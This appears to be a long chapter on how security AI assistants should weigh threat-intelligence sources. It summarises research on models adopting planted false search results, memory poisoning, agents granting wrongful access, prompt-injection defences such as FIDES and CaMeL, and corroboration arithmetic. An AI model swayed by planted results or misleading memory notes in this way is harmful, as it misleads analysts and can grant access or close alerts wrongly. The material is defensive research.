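Security assistants encounter false claims more often in documents than in one-line hints. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 418 factual questions, using web search results rewritten to support a wrong answer. When the wrong answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor named as the current one, the models adopted it 68% of the time on average. The rate was still 56% on questions they could answer correctly without searching.

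Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer between 49% and 59% of the time. Some of this is reasonable, because a recent web page is likely to be more accurate than a model's memory about facts that change quickly, and models adopted the false answer most often on those facts.

The researchers then attached a label to every search result and told six of the less advanced models to consider it.

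| Label on the results | Average adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: Reuters | 72.2% |
| Source: Reddit | 72.0% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability: Low | 70.3% |
| Reliability: High | 74.9% |

The label "Low" had the clearest effect. On matched questions, the models adopted the false answer about 4 percentage points less often with it than with "High" or no label. The rates for the labels 0.10 and 0.95 differed by about 2 points, which could be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made. The rates for Reuters and X differed by about one point, though most analysts would rate those sources very differently.

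None of the labels had a clear effect without the instruction to consider them, so a designer who prints a grade beside each passage also needs to tell the model how to use it.

The experiment was a hard test for labels because the rewritten results all supported the same wrong answer and had the same label, so the models had no better-rated page to prefer. Labels might matter more when an advisory graded B2 appears beside a blog post graded F3, because models are usually better at choosing between sources than at handling a single bad one.

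General instructions worked about as well as labels. Telling the models to compare the results with their own knowledge cut adoption to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with genuine results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicting results with further searches cut adoption to 70.0% without that loss. Adoption rose to 82.7% when the researchers pasted the altered results under a "Context" heading, as many retrieval systems do. Some models gave the false answer even when their reasoning mentioned a conflict.

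### Giving the model a record instead of a grade

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated coin to study how firmly models hold a belief once they have formed it. In one version, the prompt gave a source's estimate of the chance of heads and described the source's earlier reports as accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. The researchers then showed the model 16 new tosses.

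A good reasoner would discount the 55% source from the start and drop either source's estimate once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models the researchers ran themselves, only Qwen3-32B did both.

The wording of the question also changed the source's influence. The researchers asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the chance of heads on the next one. These questions are equivalent, but five of the six models gave the source's estimate 3 to 29 times less weight under the second wording. A model might also give the same advisory different weight if two analysts phrase a question about an address differently.

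Larger models were no better at weighing evidence. The researchers tested nine models with up to 397 billion parameters and measured how many new tosses it took to balance 64 old ones. The correct number is 64. It took the models 20 to 53 new tosses when the prompt listed the old ones individually, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals.

Writing out the arithmetic largely fixed this. When allowed to reason first, three of the models wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the result. The 64 old tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether the model saw totals or the full list. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 counted the old tosses as close to 64 in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the full list.

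A security team could apply this by printing a source's record next to its letter grade. "Right in 57 of its last 60 warnings" gives the model numbers to calculate with and distinguishes a source with 60 past cases from one with six, which a B does not. The prompt should also ask the model to write out its calculation. Threat reports are much messier than coin tosses, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether the gain carries over to them.

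### Training models to use credibility labels

Training can also make a model take labels into account. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024), Pan and colleagues further trained language models on examples with explicit credibility labels, an approach they called credibility-aware generation. The labels covered several aspects of credibility, including the source's authority, according to *AuthorityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models perceive that authority.

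The same paper lists two methods from 2025, by Deng and colleagues and by Hwang and colleagues, that reduce the influence of less reliable sources. The methods rely on scores assigned in advance or on inconsistencies between the sources.

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for people to write the labels. It assumes that credible documents tend to agree in meaning with one another, and it scores each document by its agreement with the rest. It then either works with the model from outside or changes the model's attention, which sets how much each part of the input influences the output. Changing attention requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a hosted model does not have.

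Adila and colleagues report that the method still works when many of the documents are unreliable. But scoring by agreement raises the scores of copies, so in the workstation case the blog post and the feed entry would probably outscore the advisory.

Yang and colleagues tried several standard training methods, none using labels, to make models resist false search results. The most consistent method gave the model pairs of responses to the same false result and trained it to prefer the one that resisted. This lowered adoption of false results in all three models they trained, but by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful searches raised its adoption rate by 12 points. They used only a few hundred examples, so larger training runs might do better.

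### No test with Admiralty grades

None of these experiments used Admiralty grades or security documents, and there seems to be no published test that did. The closest evidence comes from "Low" and "High" labels on web pages and from percentages attached to exam answers. A letter such as B may work worse than either, because the model must know what the letter stands for. It could also work better, since B means "usually reliable" and models seem to respond more to words than to numbers.

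A security team could test this on its own assistant by picking an address the model has no information about, asking 200 times whether it is malicious, and counting the answers. Suppose 40 answers are yes, which is a log-odds of −1.39. The team then adds a report, graded B2, that the address is malicious, and asks another 200 times. If 150 answers are now yes, the log-odds are +1.10, so the report has added 2.49. If the team's B sources give the right verdict on 90% of addresses, the report should add ln 9, or 2.20, so the model's weighting is close to correct.

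The team should then repeat the test with the same report graded E2. If E sources are right only half the time, the report should add nothing. If the model still answers yes 130 times, the report has added 2.01, and the claim is affecting the model's answers while the letter has almost no effect. A run with F2 would show whether the model treats F as the worst grade, as some published guides do. The team should leave reasoning switched on if the assistant normally uses it. It should also repeat the test with many addresses and reports, because the size of the effect varies widely between questions.

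## Do grades survive summaries and long chains of reasoning?

A grade that reaches the prompt can still disappear before anyone acts on the claim. The model condenses the passage into a summary, an analyst files the summary as a case note, and weeks later someone retrieves the note to answer another question. The grade stays with the claim only if each new text includes it.

### What a conclusion has to keep

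To carry a grade through summaries and long chains of reasoning, a system must link each conclusion to the claims that support it and give the conclusion no better grade than that of the weakest claim it requires.

In the workstation case, the conclusion that the workstation contacted an attackers' server depends on both the connection log, which shows the contact, and the advisory, which identifies the server. The log entry might get an A2, and the advisory has a B2. If either is wrong, the conclusion fails, so it can get a B2 at most. The blog post's F3 does not lower that limit because the conclusion does not depend on the post, though an analyst should still consider the post as an objection.

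A conclusion's true strength may be well below the limit. Suppose a conclusion needs five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A long chain of B2 claims can therefore lead to a conclusion that deserves a much lower grade than B2. The Admiralty scale has no way to calculate this drop, so the note should list the steps.

Some steps have no source. "The workstation is infected" also depends on the assumption that a computer that contacts such a server is probably infected. The assistant supplied that assumption itself, so the note should mark it as the assistant's inference.

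The links are useful even if the grade survives. If the response team withdraws its advisory, the company can use them to find every conclusion that relied on it.

### One claim in four texts

Here is how the advisory's claim might change when nobody keeps the grade or the links.

| Step | Text | What this step loses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | "Attackers probably used this address in March." (B2) | Nothing |
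| Summary | "Attackers use this address." | The grade, "probably" and the date |
| Case note | "Workstation contacted a confirmed attacker address." | The link to the advisory |
| Answer to a later question | "Our records confirm that this address is malicious." | Any sign that the claim came from outside the company |

The B2 claim now reads like an A1, though no attacker interfered. The address may also belong to a legitimate business by the time of the later question. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that change through use, calls the missing information "provenance loss" and notes that later checks on the wording cannot recover a source that an earlier step discarded.

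### Summaries make claims broader and more certain

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the originals, for example because the summary dropped a quantity, changed a past-tense finding to the present tense or turned a description into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The change of tense would be a serious error in a summary about an internet address, since it would present a past use as a current one.

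Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models did better, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in how broad their conclusions were.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a closely related problem, the loss of hedges (words such as "may" or "probably" that express doubt). The models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged which version sounded more certain. That model's judgements were closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual's were.

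Most of the models raised a sentence's certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The errors in the radiology sentences also accumulated with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The same may happen with threat reports, because they too describe particular cases that a model cannot know from training.

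Larger models still made these changes. Claude Opus 4.7 altered the certainty of 27% of the radiology sentences it paraphrased, and GPT-5.4 altered 19%. For scientific sentences, instructions that included preserving certainty reduced the share of altered paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often, which removes the overall bias, but any one note can still overstate or understate certainty. When models rewrote whole radiology reports, the rates were only 2% to 5%, though Belem and colleagues had not validated that measure as thoroughly.

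Turning down the randomness of a model's output may not help either. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at the lowest setting, but Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

Some types of hedge may also survive summaries better than others. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hedges. Summaries may therefore drop an analyst's "looks like" more often than an agency's "likely".

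Some software calculates how certain its wording should be. *DeepFaith* (2026), a system that writes reports on multi-stage cyber attacks, uses the highest probability that its model gives to any stage. A high value permits a flat statement, and a low one calls for cautious wording. This value measures the model's confidence in the stage, and its formula has no term for who supplied the evidence.

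*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, found no system that fully met a stricter standard. The standard requires a report to state well-calibrated confidence, show where sources disagree, and let readers trace every claim to a source. An analyst must also review the report for errors and hostile content.

### How models act on a stored note

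In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested what happens when an assistant later acts on such a note. The experiment used memory products, which condense conversations into facts the assistant can look up later. Given a casual remark that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator, two products, mem0 and LangMem, stored it as an established fact every time.

An access-control agent then used notes like this to decide on Alice's requests, although she was only allowed to view files. When the note read "Alice's clearance is admin", the agent wrongly granted 81% of her requests on all five models tested. When it read "Alice is probably an admin", the rate was 0% on the two Claude models and 24% to 40% on the others. Attributing the flat claim to a user lowered the rate on only one model. Adding "reportedly", a common word in threat reports, did not lower the rate on four of the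 five.

The same thing happened with a claim that had once been true. Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that the memory software never received. The agent granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Adding an "unverified" tag to mem0's notes reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. When the agent was told not to trust the note, it refused to decide even when the note was correct. Telling the memory software to preserve hedges worked better. It reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% and left confident, correct statements usable. When the agent could also check a staff directory, the three models tested made no wrong grants.

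These were small, constructed scenarios, and the directory was always right. Still, a grade beside an unqualified sentence looks much like the "unverified" tag, so a case note should also state the doubt in the sentence. "The response team thinks attackers probably used this address in March" is safer than "Attacker address (B2)". The assistant should also follow the link to the advisory before it acts on the note.

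### Noticing a flaw and crediting the source anyway

A model can also lose track of a source's quality within a single answer. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated figures such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, sometimes backed an estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400. A sample that size should give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times as wide as the analyst's.

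When the models saw this claim alone and had to review its statistics, they identified the fault in 95% to 100% of cases. They also criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted only answers that named the specific fault. The models were much worse at finding a fault that required specialist knowledge. The best of them found the fault in the marketing example 23% of the time.

To see how the models used the same claims among four sources, Pradhan and Goley measured

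influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

If the others average 82%, the analyst claims 49% and the model's answer is 55%, the analyst's influence is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82. A value of 0 means the analyst's figure had no effect on the model's answer, and 1 means the model's answer matched the analyst's figure.

When the analyst disagreed with all three others, adding valid statistics to a sound description of the method increased the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. The models also picked the analyst with the impossible statistics as the most credible source 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% when the analyst gave only a figure.

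Five of the models showed their reasoning. In the customer example, they questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and in roughly half to three-quarters of those they still sided with the analyst.

Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. A checklist that named the exact faults lowered the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also lowered the influence of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which seems slightly harsh because the checklist reduced the influence of the impossible statistics more. But the impossible statistics still had some influence, and two other models gave them more weight with the checklist than without it. A designer would also rarely know in advance which faults to list.

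The information may be lost inside the model. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models. The classifiers could distinguish valid numbers from impossible ones when a claim appeared alone, but did little better than chance when it appeared among the four sources.

This suggests that a security assistant should check each document in a separate call and store the result before another call combines the documents. Pradhan and Goley did not test that design, and the combining step might still give the stored result too little weight. They also tested models older than the current ones, and real investigations vary more than a fixed chat with four sources.

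### The evidence behind a belief

A note can preserve a conclusion correctly but lose how much evidence supported it. Li and colleagues ran coin-toss experiments showing that models can badly miscount old evidence. They distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth.

The response teams with records of 7 out of 10 and 700 out of 1,000 both had a rate of 70%, but three more errors substantially lowered only the first team's rate.

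To measure a belief's weight, Li and colleagues showed a model some old tosses, then m new ones, and calculated

weight = m × a / S

where a is how strongly the final estimate follows the share of heads in the old tosses, and S is how strongly it follows the share in the new ones. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a perfect reasoner who knew nothing about the coin beforehand has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82 (the 82 is the 80 tosses plus 2 for the initial uncertainty), which gives a weight of 16 × 4, or 64.

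They then compared a full list of 64 tosses with a summary of the totals. They chose cases in which a model gave almost the same estimate from the list as from the summary, and added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary. Since the direction of the error varies by model, a designer can't fix it with a single correction.

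Stating the amount of evidence did not reliably help. In the three smallest models, a summary of 64 tosses should have had eight times the weight of a summary of eight tosses, but it had at most 3.5 times the weight. Li and colleagues therefore advise preserving a belief's weight in memory summaries, but they say that stating the count works only if the model also calculates with it.

This matters when a new report contradicts an old note. A note that an address is "probably malicious" could rest on one advisory or on six incidents that the company investigated itself. The assistant should change its view much more readily in the first case, but it can't tell from the wording which case it is dealing with.

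### Keeping labels in ordinary code

Designers can use ordinary code, rather than the model, to keep track of grades. In information-flow control, the code gives each piece of data an integrity label based on how far the system trusts its origin, and copies that label to anything derived from it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system of this kind called FIDES. In its simplest form, it follows the two-label rule already described for trust tiers, under which anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The code applies the rule without interpreting the text, so no wording in a document can improve the label. Before an important action, such as sending a message, the code checks the labels on the request and refuses the action if they break the rules for that tool.

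This resembles the weakest-support rule but is stricter, because the code can't tell which passages the model used. It treats every passage in the model's input as essential to the conclusion, so a single planted blog post could stop a justified block.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the actions. The planning model receives only a name that stands for the text. To get information from the text, it can query a separate model that has no tools and restrict the reply to a fixed format such as yes or no. Since a yes or no is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions, the designers can let the planning model use it.

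CaMeL, another design from 2025, also keeps untrusted data away from the planning model, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a layer that checks each tool call by the origin of its data. CaMeL does not change the model, so it suits companies that rent one. Its plans use a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

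Labels can hold more than two values. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. The code merges these lists when it combines data. A security team could use such a list to look up each source's current letter grade whenever someone opens an old note. If the response team fell from B to C, the change would show on every conclusion that used its advisories.

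The label also has to survive storage. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that FIDES cannot recover the origin of a derived note once the assistant has saved it to memory. MemLineage binds a label to each stored entry cryptographically. In one test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document and retrieved only the summary in a later session. The summary kept its "derived-untrusted" label, and the software blocked a sensitive action. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such systems, that this protection requires recording an entry's origin when it is written.

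### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without protection, 152 injected instructions succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent. By the researchers' own count, none succeeded when the code enforced the label rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
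|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss in three of the four groups. A better model also helped. FIDES reached 68% on the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, and current models would probably do better. But some failures were intended, because the rules forbid tasks such as following payment instructions in an untrusted file. A security assistant would often face this restriction, since most of its evidence comes from outside the company.

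### Why a label cannot settle whether a claim is true

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) distinguishes between whether a label is correct and how useful a correct label is. An integrity label records where data came from, much like an Admiralty letter without the number. The response team's advisory is still labelled "trusted" if it lists the wrong address, and the code then lets the assistant block a legitimate service. Information from the anonymous blogger is labelled "untrusted" even when it is right.

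The restricted replies have a similar weakness. The planning model might query whether the address belongs to an update service, and the separate model might return a false yes based on the attacker's blog post. That reply is enough to justify closing the alert. A designer can prevent this by treating an untrusted yes like a mention-tier claim, which may open an investigation but never close one.

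FIDES also treats replies to the user as harmless, so its usual rules check only tool calls. Those rules could stop the assistant from closing the alert, but not from telling the analyst that the address is safe, and the analyst might then close the alert.

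## When do several reports count as corroboration?

If several documents call the same address malicious, the assistant has to work out how many separate pieces of evidence it has. The Admiralty scale gives a claim a 1 only when independent sources confirm it, but the official wording that Icard quotes does not define "independent".

### Origin, access and method

Two sources are independent if a mistake by one would not make the same mistake by the other more likely. To check this, an analyst can ask who first made the observation (origin), what data or people they relied on (access) and how they reached their conclusion (method).

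In the workstation case, the blog post and the community feed entry have the same origin. Other cases are harder to spot. If two vendors separately analyse the same malware sample from a public collection, and someone uploaded the wrong file, both reports will be wrong. If each vendor has its own sample but lists every address the sample contacts, both lists might include an ordinary time server that the malware uses to check the clock.

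Copying is very common in this field. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) counted 8.4 million occurrences of YARA rules, which are patterns for recognising malware, in 1,853 repositories. Most were duplicates, copied in instead of linked to the original. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) studied two leading vendors of expensive reports and found that even these reports often draw on the work of researchers who publish openly. Some include screenshots of the tweets that first described an attack.

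Machines can also make one observation look like several. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless programs that looked suspicious and contacted a traceable web domain whenever anyone ran them. They sent a different program to each of 30 security vendors. The program they sent to one platform later ran on the systems of an estimated 37 other organisations. A defender looking at those 37 sightings might conclude that an attack was spreading, when they all came from one upload.

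The same researchers also tested the effect of a shared method. They wrapped WinRAR, an ordinary file-compression program, in a type of packaging that malware often uses, and submitted it in six places. Between 31 and 40 of the 72 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many engines at once, flagged it as malicious. The engines seem to have reacted to the packaging, so their agreement was little evidence of whether the program inside was malicious.

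### The Niger uranium papers

In circular reporting, one piece of information returns through several channels and looks like confirmation. The reports of Iraq's supposed purchase of uranium from Niger are a well-known example, and the US Senate intelligence committee's 2004 inquiry described how they reached Washington.

Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA issued three reports from a foreign intelligence service about a reported sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that appeared to document the sale. The next month, a French official told the Americans that France also had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. An analyst could easily have counted the foreign service, the papers and France as three sources.

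In March 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic. The Americans learned that month that the French had based their assessment on the same papers. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the foreign service's February 2002 report, which gave the supposed text of the agreement, contained the same errors as the forgeries. All three apparent sources therefore led back to one set of forged papers.

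Lord Butler's 2004 review found that Britain, by contrast, had intelligence from several other sources and had not seen the forgeries when it made its assessment. The forgeries therefore did not discredit every report of Iraqi interest in African uranium, although US inspectors later found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

Threat feeds can also obscure where their data came from. Li, Dunn and colleagues point out in *Reading the Tea Leaves* that when a service combines submissions from many organisations, its subscribers may no longer be able to tell how those organisations collected the data.

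### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose the analyst gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A source that gives the right verdict 60% of the time then supports it. This multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If three such sources are independent, the analyst can multiply by 1.5 three times:

odds = (1/4) × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.84

That is a probability of 46%. If two of the sources copied the first, only one factor counts, and the probability is 27%.

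Often the analyst only suspects copying. If a later source copies the first with probability c, and otherwise makes its own judgement with reliability r, its agreement multiplies the odds by

(c + (1 − c) × r) / (c + (1 − c) × (1 − r))

The factor is 1.5 when c is 0, and 1 when c is 1, because a source that certainly copied adds no evidence. If each later source has an even chance of having copied, c is 0.5 and the factor is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

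| Reports supporting the claim | Odds multiplied by | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source, 60% reliable | 1.5 | 27% |
| Three, of which two copied the first | 1.5 | 27% |
| Three, with an even chance that each later one copied | 1.96 | 33% |
| Three independent sources | 3.4 | 46% |
| One source, 90% reliable | 9 | 69% |

Even with three independent reports, the claim is more likely to be false than true. A team would need six independent 60% sources to outweigh one 90% source, so it may gain more by finding one good source than by collecting weak ones.

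### Estimating reliability from agreement

This arithmetic requires a reliability figure for each source, and a company rarely has one. Truth-discovery methods estimate reliability from how often sources agree. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979 to estimate how often clinicians made mistakes when nobody knew the right answers. It works as follows when applied to verdicts on addresses.

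1. Take the majority verdict on each address as a first guess at the truth.
2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each source is right when an address is malicious and when it is harmless.
3. Recalculate the probability that each address is malicious, giving more weight to the sources that did better in step 2.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

This works well if the sources make separate mistakes, because a careless source will often disagree with the others. But Step 3 multiplies the sources' factors together, which assumes that the sources are independent.

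Suppose a response team and three feeds each judge 100 addresses. The feeds all copy one list, so they always agree. The team is right on all 100 and disagrees with the feeds on 20. The majority verdict follows the feeds every time, so step 2 rates each feed 100% reliable and the team 80%. Step 3 then gives the feeds even more weight, and the figures never change. The true figures are 80% for each feed and 100% for the team. Testing 10,000 addresses would make the same wrong estimates look more precise.

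One remedy is to detect copying. In 2009 the database researchers Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava proposed that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Li and colleagues found GitHub's address in one malware feed and Dropbox's in another. If both feeds had made both mistakes, that would have been a stronger sign of copying than if both had listed a notorious attack server. A shared method can also produce shared mistakes, as the WinRAR test suggests, but the analyst should still count such reports as less than two full sources.

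In the example, the company could treat the three feeds as one source. That leaves two sources that disagree on 20 addresses, and the verdicts alone can't show which is right. If an analyst investigates five of the 20 and finds the team right on all five, the company has a sound reason to prefer the team.

### Most indicators appear in only one feed

Requiring two sources for every indicator would mean discarding most threat intelligence. Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of internet addresses from December 2017 to July 2018. Of the addresses listed for scanning (probing other computers for weaknesses), 73% appeared in only one scan feed. The figure was 88% for password guessing and over 97% for the other categories, such as malware servers.

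Better feeds would not solve this problem. Bouwman and colleagues compared the two paid vendors' indicators for 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track, and found an average overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0%, depending on the type of indicator. Reports that describe groups' targets, motives and methods overlap somewhat more. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, analysed 13,308 reports from two decades and found an average overlap of 23.4% among the 30 most prolific vendors, but only 1.3% across all vendors. Vendors often use different names for the same group, which may hide some agreement.

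A second source is especially hard to find for a new threat. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large sharing community's blocklist. Existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of its domains when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of its COVID-19-related domains.

Indicators reported by only one source are often correct. Li and colleagues checked the scan feeds against a network telescope, a block of over 16 million mostly unused addresses where repeated unexpected contact is a good sign of scanning. In the telescope's data, 85% of the listed addresses had behaved like scanners, although most appeared in only one feed.

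*TIBlender* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2026) describes a system that collects posts from X, Reddit, Telegram and Discord, investigates them with language models and tools such as domain registration records, and writes threat reports. Over 31 days, between 83.0% and 99.6% of the system's indicators were missing from each of six public feeds. Two security engineers then examined 500 reports that shared at least one indicator with the feeds and 500 that shared none. They judged that 2.2% of the first group and 1.8% of the second did not describe a real, actionable threat, so overlap with the feeds made almost no difference. But the system had already dropped weakly supported cases, so the result does not show that raw social media posts are this accurate.

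Where feeds do overlap, copying may be the reason. Bouwman and colleagues chose some open feeds because other feeds often reuse them. Two of the feeds they compared, AlienVault and CINSscore, shared about 80% of their addresses. Li and colleagues found that 93% of one small password-guessing feed also appeared in a much larger one. They checked which feed had listed the shared addresses first, but could not tell whether either had copied. A rule that only counts feeds could therefore accept many copies and reject many original reports.

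A missing second listing is also weak evidence against a claim. All the scan feeds together listed less than 2% of the scanners that the telescope detected, so the other feeds would miss a real scanner roughly 98% of the time. An address's absence from those feeds therefore multiplies the odds that it is a scanner by about 0.98, which lowers an 80% probability only to 79.7%. Even if the other feeds caught 30% of scanners, the probability would fall only to 74%.

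### What a better rule should count

These figures are a good argument against counting feeds, but not against requiring different kinds of evidence. The telescope confirmed far more addresses than a second feed would have. Requiring an exact match is also too strict, because two reports can support the same claim about an attack even if they list different addresses. In the experiment by Galloway and colleagues, an average of 27.5 engines flagged a test program, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted and about one flagged the domain.

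The company can also keep uncorroborated indicators and require support only before certain actions. *TIBlender* gives a rough idea of how many real threats an evidence requirement misses. The system dropped 3,269 cases for lack of evidence, and the engineers examined 1,000 of them at random. Nine were real threats, including six new ones that did not yet have enough support. At that rate, the system missed about 29 real threats while producing 8,288 reports. This is a small share, though a new threat may matter more than a routine one.

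### A written rule for the workstation case

The rule below uses the trust tiers described earlier, in which a B2 claim falls in the action tier, a C3 claim in the evidence tier and an F3 claim in the mention tier.

1. Trace each report to whoever first made the observation. All reports whose origin nobody can establish count together as one origin.
2. Two origins are separate only if different observers worked from different data. If they used the same method, check whether it could have misled both.
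3. The reports must describe the same period, because addresses change hands. Meng and colleagues found that contradictions between old and recent evidence tripped up general models in about 18% of test cases and security agents in about 10%.
4. The assistant's own notes and earlier conclusions never count as an origin.
5. The support required depends on the action.

| Action | Support required |
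|---|---|
| Open an alert or keep one open | One claim from any tier |
| Block an address that no company computer has used | One claim from the evidence tier |
| Temporarily block an address in use | One claim from the action tier |
| Isolate a critical server | One claim from the action tier and one from a separate origin in the evidence tier, plus a person's approval |
| Close an alert | Two claims from separate origins in the action tier, and no unanswered action-tier claim against closing |

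In the workstation case, the advisory alone justifies a temporary block. The blog post and its copy come from a single origin in the mention tier, so they are not enough to close the alert, but they give the analyst something to check.

The company's own logs can show whether the workstation contacted the address, when, how often and how much data it sent. If the company also records which program made each connection, the logs can show whether the printer's update program was responsible. They cannot show who controls the server. Hourly contact would fit both an update service and malware. If the sensors do not cover part of the network, the absence of a record proves little.

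Contact between a genuine program and its maker may still be unsafe. In April 2026, *TIBlender* reported that download links on the website of CPUID, which makes popular hardware-monitoring tools, were sending visitors to an attacker-controlled server. To close the workstation alert, the analyst would therefore want a record that the update program made the contact, confirmation from the manufacturer that the address belongs to its service, and an answer from the response team about its advisory.

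### What to do while waiting

Waiting for another vendor to list the address is a poor plan. In the 44 cases where one of the paid vendors in Bouwman's study eventually listed the other's indicator, the delay averaged about a month. The company should look for other kinds of evidence and set a deadline, such as the end of the day, for a person to decide.

Until then, the assistant can hold the alert open without giving a verdict. If the workstation has little access to anything important, it can also monitor the connection and record more detail. A temporary block is better if data may be leaving the network, though it could show an attacker that someone has noticed. The assistant should ask a person at once if the workstation can reach a critical system or if a block would interrupt work.

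The company can also ask the response team how it knows. A reply such as "We saw malware contact this address on 3 May" would give the claim a clear origin, method and date. If the team relied on a vendor's report, the company could not count that report as separate support.

### Testing the stricter rule for closing alerts

The table asks for much more evidence to close an alert than to keep it open. Whether this is reasonable depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that wrongly closing an alert costs the equivalent of 100 hours of work, and keeping a false alarm open costs one hour. Closing is worthwhile only if

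P × 100 < (1 − P) × 1

where P is the probability that the address is malicious. P must therefore be below about 1%.

If the analyst starts with a 20% chance of an attack, the evidence that the address is harmless must divide the odds by at least 25, to a probability of about 1%, before the alert can close. Three independent 60% sources divide the odds by 3.4, which leaves a 7% chance of an attack. One 95% source leaves 1.3%, which is still slightly too high. Two independent 90% sources leave 0.3%, so the alert can close. A single 60% source that calls the address malicious raises the probability to 27%, but this doesn't change the decision, because the alert should already stay open at 20%.

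The result is sensitive to the assumed losses. If a missed attack lost the company only ten hours, the limit would be about 9%, and three independent 60% sources would be enough to close the alert. A company could reasonably use a looser rule for a public display screen than for a payroll server.

An attacker could also exploit the lenient side of the rule. An enterprise may receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, according to the Fuchs figure cited earlier. If planted posts kept 2% of them open and each took an analyst an hour, analysts would lose 60 hours a day. A mention-tier claim should therefore keep an alert open only for a limited time and at low priority. After that, a person should review the open alerts, starting with those on the most important computers.

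A team could check its settings by replaying past alerts under this rule and under one that demands equal support in both directions, then comparing the attacks missed and the hours spent. It would also need to investigate a random sample of the alerts that nobody examined at the time. Otherwise, it would count any attack hidden among them as a correct closure.

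## Does requiring corroboration protect an automated investigation?

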